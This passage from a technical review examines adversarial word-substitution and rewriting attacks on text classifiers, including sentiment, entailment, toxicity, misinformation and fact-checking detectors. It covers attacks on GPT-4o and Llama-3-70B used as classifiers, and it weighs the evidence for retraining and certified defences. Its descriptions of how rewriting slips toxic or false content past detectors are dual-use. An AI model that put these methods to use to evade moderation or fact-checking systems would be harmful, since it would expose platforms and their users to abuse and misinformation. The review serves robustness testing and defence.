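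A likelier reason for the high figure on AG News is that several words in a news story can point to its label. One adjective may decide the sentiment of a short film review, but a report of a football match may name a league, two teams and a stadium, all of which point to "sports". The attack then has to replace several of these names, which have few synonyms. A tester can check how concentrated the evidence is by deleting the highest-ranked word from each text and counting how often the predicted label changes.

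Which tasks are hardest to attack also depends on the attack's constraints. Of the five datasets that Morris and colleagues attacked, IMDB was the hardest for TextFooler but the second easiest for TFAdjusted, which has stricter constraints, while Yelp went from third hardest to hardest.

### Fake news and the direction of the error

The fake-news classifier kept the highest accuracy under attack. Jin and colleagues found that it was easy to make the classifier label real articles as fake with TextFooler, but much harder to make it label fake articles as real. They did not publish separate figures for the two directions.

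The overall success rate of 80% could hide a large gap between real and fake articles. Suppose a sample has 50 of each, all labelled correctly, and the attack flips the labels of 80. If it flips all 50 real articles, it flips only 30 of the fake ones, or 60%. Someone who wants to keep fake news off a website needs the 60% figure, while a publisher worried that its reports will be blocked needs the 100% figure. A test should therefore report success separately for each original label.

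Jin and colleagues said only that the asymmetry matched intuition. One possible explanation is that the classifier associates odd wording with fake news. Clumsy replacements would then push every article towards "fake", which helps the attack on real articles and hinders it on fake ones. A tester could check this by replacing random words in real articles without querying the model. If the classifier then labels many of them "fake", it is reacting to awkward wording in general, and the attack's search explains little of its success on real articles.

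### Entailment, where a near-synonym can change the answer

In an entailment task, the label describes the relation between two sentences, so a small change of meaning can change the correct label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence is "a kid with red hat is running" and the second is "a kid is running". The second follows from the first. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, it no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy. The correct label is then "neutral", and a model that predicts it has made no mistake. The same replacement in a film review would not change the sentiment.

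Whether a replacement is safe depends on the original label and on whether the new word is broader or narrower than the old one. For a simple statement in the second sentence, the rules are:

| Correct label | Replacements that preserve it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Same meaning or broader | "kid" → "person" |
| Contradiction | Same meaning or narrower | "kid" → "girl" |
| Neutral | Same meaning only | "kid" → "child" |

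Negation reverses the rules for entailment and contradiction. "No kid is running" implies "no girl is running", but not "no person is running". Word vectors can't enforce these rules because they measure how close two words are, not which is broader.

Edits also seem more likely to change the correct answer for SNLI pairs than for film reviews. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and edited texts, the labels matched for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Part of TextFooler's 96% success rate on SNLI may therefore come from such edits.

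### Toxic comments and tweets

Bespalov and colleagues tested ToxicTrap on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and on tweets. The attack starts only from toxic texts that the detector has flagged. The last row of the table is the share flagged before the attack multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

| | Wikipedia, binary | Wikipedia, multi-label | Tweets, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
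| Toxic share of training texts | 5% | 5% | 83% |
| Toxic test texts flagged before the attack | 60% | 65% | 97% |
| Attack success rate | 99.3% | 98.8% | 72.2% |
| Words changed | 6.8% | 7.0% | 19.4% |
| Toxic test texts still flagged after the attack | 0.4% | 0.8% | 26.8% |

The binary Wikipedia detector missed 40% of toxic comments even without any adversarial edits. The attack success rate excludes these comments, so a tester who reads only that figure would overlook this serious weakness.

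The difference in training data may explain much of the gap between comments and tweets. If an edit turns an abusive word into one the detector doesn't recognise, the prediction depends on the remaining text. A detector trained on data that is 95% benign is then probably more likely to predict "benign" than one trained on data that is 83% toxic. The detectors also differ in their underlying models and sets of labels, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A tester could check the effect of training data by retraining one detector on samples with different shares of toxic text and attacking each version.

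ToxicTrap changed 19.4% of the words in tweets despite a stated cap of 10%, and successful attacks on a retrained version of the tweet detector changed 33% on average. The cap probably did not apply to these tests. Rounding is unlikely to explain the excess, because rounding the cap up to whole words would allow at most 25% in a text of four or more words. An average of 33% would therefore require many successes on texts of three words or fewer.

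Besides the successes that removed the insult, some started from a tweet whose original label is doubtful. One tweet complains that the neighbours hate the writer for smoking weed and playing loud music. Many readers would have called it harmless, but in the published examples every version of the attack had to change "weed" to "pot" before the classifier labelled it "benign". The dataset's creators collected tweets by searching for words from a list of hate-speech terms, which makes it easy for a classifier to learn to detect the words instead of the abuse.

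### Misinformation detectors

The BODEGA benchmark covers four kinds of misinformation detection, and the 2024 CheckThat! contest added a fifth, COVID-19 misinformation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues entered BeamAttack, which uses beam search and takes its replacements from a masked language model. They published its results alongside the benchmark's earlier results for TextFooler. The contest organisers also included a victim model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining, and trained it for extra robustness. The table gives the share of all inputs whose predicted label changed.

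| Task | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, small recurrent network | BeamAttack, BERT | BeamAttack, robust RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News bias, judged by style | 92% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Propaganda | 77% | 85% | 98% | 97% |
| Fact-checking against Wikipedia | 70% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 41% | 64% | 80% | 87% |
| COVID-19 misinformation | – | – | 98% | 100% |

Style-based news classification was the easiest to attack, perhaps because replacing words directly alters the style. Rumour detection was the hardest for every combination of attack and model except BeamAttack against the recurrent network, where the success rate was 100%. Rumour detection may be harder to attack because a thread contains several messages, so the evidence may be more spread out than in a single sentence, but neither team tested this explanation.

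Robust training did not lower BeamAttack's success rate, though it sometimes increased the number of queries the attack needed. On propaganda, the attack needed 10,287 queries per text against the robust RoBERTa and 1,373 against BERT, and its average score for preserving meaning was 0.55 against the robust RoBERTa and 0.77 against BERT. On fact-checking, it needed 499 queries against the robust RoBERTa, about a third as many as against BERT. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each model and task, so some of these differences may come from the settings.

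Once almost every attack succeeds, the success rate no longer distinguishes between models, and the validity of the attacks matters more. BeamAttack, the TextTrojaners team's entry, preserved the meaning in only 7% of the fact-checking examples that annotators read.

### From older networks to BERT and RoBERTa

Pretraining gave BERT some protection against TextFooler. Under attack, BERT classified 11.5% of short film reviews and 13.6% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 2.8% and 0% for a convolutional network. Fooling BERT also required changing more words on all five classification datasets. The advantage was small, however, and did not extend to every task. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy under attack was 4.0%, compared with 5.1% for ESIM, an older recurrent network.

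Some published comparisons between models are far less reliable. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, reported that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa, and called the model's resilience "remarkable". But in their most detailed results, the attack ran on only seven inputs, because RoBERTa had already misclassified the other 13 of the 20 sampled. With no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%.

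The models' low accuracy before the attack is a bigger problem. In a test on 100 reviews, RoBERTa scored 35% and BERT scored 48%, while random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced task with two labels. A classifier that gives every text the same label would have low accuracy and an attack success rate of 0%, because no edit can change its output. Before accepting a claim of robustness, a reader should check that the model performs well on unedited text and that its predictions include every label.

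### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text from an instruction alone, without training on examples of the task. Sultana and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B this way on four tasks: detecting spam, hateful or offensive speech, toxic comments and fake news. The table compares two attacks. PromptAttack prompts a language model to add typing errors, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text, without telling it how the victim model responds. Dynamic Deceptor uses the victim model's answers to guide each revision.

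| Data | PromptAttack, Llama-3-70B | PromptAttack, GPT-4o | Dynamic Deceptor, Llama-3-70B | Dynamic Deceptor, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 0% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Second spam dataset | 0% | 0% | 61.3% | 47.4% |
| Hateful or offensive speech | 1.1% | 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 0% | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| Fake news (LIAR) | 0% | 1.2% | 100% | 65.5% |

Unguided edits almost never worked, while guided rewriting often did. But Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewritten texts and found that many had lost what made the original harmful. Hateful messages had become less aggressive, spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, and some fake news had gained invented scenarios. A model that stops flagging a message that is no longer offensive has classified it correctly, so the success rates for Dynamic Deceptor are upper limits, and the true rates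 could be much lower.

Sultana and colleagues did not run a greedy attack, so their results don't show how well greedy search would work. PromptAttack doesn't use the model's probabilities, so its failure is weak evidence about a search that does. The greedy attack BAE did lower the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a much smaller language model, in tests by Dubrovsky and colleagues. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both date from 2024, so none of these figures describes the models in use today.

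#### Whether the probabilities are available

Attacks such as TextFooler need the model's output probabilities. Llama-3-70B has public weights, so anyone who runs it can read the logits for each possible answer. Sultana and colleagues' claim that modern language models do not expose these probabilities is therefore wrong for one of the two models they tested. For a model behind a commercial service, access depends on what the provider returns, so a tester should check the current documentation.

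If a service returns only a randomly sampled answer, a tester can estimate the answer's probability by repeating the question. With 100 repetitions and a true probability of 0.90, the standard error is three percentage points. That error is too large for ranking words, where typical differences may be one or two points, and the repetition requires 100 times as many queries. A label-only attack is usually better.

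Randomness in a classifier's answers can also inflate an attack's success rate. Suppose a classifier gives a wrong answer to a certain text 2% of the time, even without edits. An attacker who submits ten equivalent versions has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of getting at least one wrong answer. A fair test needs a control that submits the unedited text as many times as the attack submits its rewrites.

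#### Fact-checking systems built from several parts

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) tests fact-checking systems that search for evidence before a language model judges a claim. Rewriting whole sentences, with up to ten queries per claim, fooled three modern systems on 20% to 40% of claims. TextFooler and three similar attacks succeeded on at most 3.9%. These attacks need probabilities, which the systems don't return, so the researchers ran them on a RoBERTa stand-in and then tried the resulting text on the real systems.

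This comparison is unfair to the word-level attacks because they too were limited to ten queries. The claims averaged 103 characters, or roughly 17 words. TextFooler needs more than ten queries just to rank the words of such a claim, so it would usually reach the limit before replacing any words. The limit also makes little sense for a stand-in, which the attacker can query freely. The experiment had no control for random answers, and the published confidence intervals don't account for them.

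The data also make the systems' accuracy look better than it is. About 85% of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would score about 85%. The best of the three modern systems scored 86.2%, and the others scored 82.4% and 71.2%. In most of the attacks, the rewriting probably made a false claim look true, but the results don't separate these cases from true claims made to look false.

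### Transfer between models

To measure transfer, Jin and colleagues took examples that had fooled one model and tested other models' accuracy on them. On IMDB, transfer was mostly weak. BERT was 90.2% accurate on examples made against a convolutional network, almost the same as its 90.9% on ordinary reviews. The convolutional network's accuracy dropped the most, from 89.2% to 74.9%, on examples made against a recurrent network. On SNLI, accuracy dropped by 22 to 35 points.

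Transfer could be higher on SNLI even if the models share no weakness, because some word changes may alter the correct label. If changing "kid" to "girl" makes "neutral" the correct label, every good model will switch to "neutral", and each switch will count as a transferred success. The same problem affects Sultana and colleagues' results. Between 68% and 100% of their successful examples also fooled classifiers not used in the attack, but a message that has lost its offensive content should pass any good classifier. When transfer rates are very high, reading a sample of the texts can help show whether the models fail in the same way.

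Jin and colleagues also concluded that examples made against the most accurate model, BERT, transferred best. Their figures support this in only one of the four possible comparisons. In one of the other three, examples made against ESIM reduced the accuracy of InferSent, another older entailment model, to 49.4%, whereas those made against BERT reduced it only to 58.2%. These results give no good reason to choose a stand-in model by its accuracy alone.

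Adversarial examples transfer weakly between models, which limits what a tester can learn from a fixed collection of them. A new model that correctly classifies examples made against an old one may have different weaknesses, which only a fresh attack on the new model can find.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

Adding adversarial examples to the training data has produced very different results. Jin and colleagues collected examples that had fooled BERT on film reviews and SNLI, then retrained it on the enlarged datasets. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The table converts these accuracies to attack success rates for comparison with ToxicTrap's results, assuming that accuracy on unedited text stayed the same.

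| Classifier | Attack success before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (Jin and colleagues) | 87% | About 78% |
| SNLI (Jin and colleagues) | 96% | About 91% |
| Wikipedia comments, binary (Bespalov and colleagues) | 99% | 60% |
| Wikipedia comments, multi-label (Bespalov and colleagues) | 99% | 72% |
| Offensive tweets (Bespalov and colleagues) | 72% | 11% |

Morris and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment and found no significant gain. They averaged over five training runs, which makes their result more reliable than one from a single run.

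ToxicTrap's much larger gains probably have to do with the fact that it edits only toxic texts, so every adversarial example in the retraining data has a toxic label. A detector can lower the attack's success rate by learning that strange spellings and odd synonyms mean "toxic", without getting better at recognising abuse. TextFooler attacks both positive and negative reviews, so its edits appear with both labels and don't indicate either one. ToxicTrap's character edits may make the shortcut easier to learn, since lookalike letters from other alphabets rarely occur in ordinary text.

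Bespalov and colleagues found that retraining barely changed the detectors' scores on unedited text. For tweets, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, went from 0.730 to 0.738. This doesn't rule out that the detectors learned to flag misspellings and swapped synonyms instead of harmful content, because ordinary test texts contain few such edits. A better check would make the same edits to harmless texts. If the retrained detector flags many of them, it is reacting to the edits and may penalise people who make typing errors.

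Bespalov and colleagues also trained a tweet detector on examples from five other attacks, and ToxicTrap then succeeded on only 6% of inputs. They described ToxicTrap as an unseen attack in this test, but only its combination of edits was new. The five attacks already included every kind of edit it uses: replacing words with one of 20 embedding neighbours, inserting and deleting letters, swapping neighbouring letters, and substituting lookalike characters. This detector also did worse on unedited tweets, with an F1 score of 0.685. A better test of whether retraining protects against new attacks would leave an entire kind of edit, such as paraphrasing, out of the training examples.

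### Training for certified robustness

Retraining on examples gives no guarantee about edits that the attack didn't find. Certified training instead tries to limit how much any permitted edit can change the model's output. Bouri and colleagues' S-GBT does this for convolutional and recurrent networks by bounding both the slope and the curvature of the output. If a replacement changes the numbers that represent a text by δ, output i changes by at most

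Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

Here M_ij is an upper limit on how fast output i changes with input number j, and T_ijk is an upper limit on how fast that rate changes with input number k. The second sum includes pairs of different inputs, so it covers edits that have a larger effect together than separately. During training, the method multiplies the sum of all M values and the sum of all T values by a weight each and adds them to the usual loss. This pushes the network towards small slopes and gentle curves.

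Suppose the outputs are logits, every M is 2, every T is 4, and an edit changes one input number by 0.5. Each logit can then change by at most 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 1.5. The gap between two logits can shrink by at most 3, so a gap of 4.6 guarantees that the label stays the same. If the edit changes two input numbers by 0.5 each, the limit for each logit rises to 2 + 2 = 4. The gap can then shrink by at most 8, so a gap of 4.6 no longer guarantees that the label stays the same, although there may be no edit that changes it.

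The main results in the paper do not measure this guarantee. Bouri and colleagues call the 90.7% on Yahoo Answers "certified robust accuracy", but it is the convolutional network's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, and a stronger attack could lower it. The figure also covers only questions that the network classified correctly before the attack, so multiplying it by the accuracy on unedited text estimates the accuracy under attack for all questions. GBM, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, limits the slope but not the curvature.

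| Training method | Accuracy on unedited text | Accuracy under attack, on inputs first labelled correctly | Estimated accuracy under attack, on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |

On this estimate, S-GBT's lead over GBM shrinks from 23 points to eight, and it comes with a loss of more than nine points on unedited text. Even that lead is uncertain, because the figures for the five rival defences may cover all inputs. Their accuracy under attack is lower than their accuracy on unedited text in every test, as it would be if all inputs were counted. Bouri and colleagues give a single definition for every method, but if the rivals' figures did cover all inputs, GBM's 67.3% would be higher than S-GBT's 57.4%. Either way, S-GBT is far more robust than standard training against the attacks tested.

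For the recurrent network, Bouri and colleagues compute the bounds only for the last step in each reading direction. A guarantee for a whole text would also need a limit on how far a change to an earlier word can shift the network's internal state at that step. They did not derive bounds for transformers such as BERT. The method also assumes that edits don't change the number of words, so it doesn't cover insertions or deletions.
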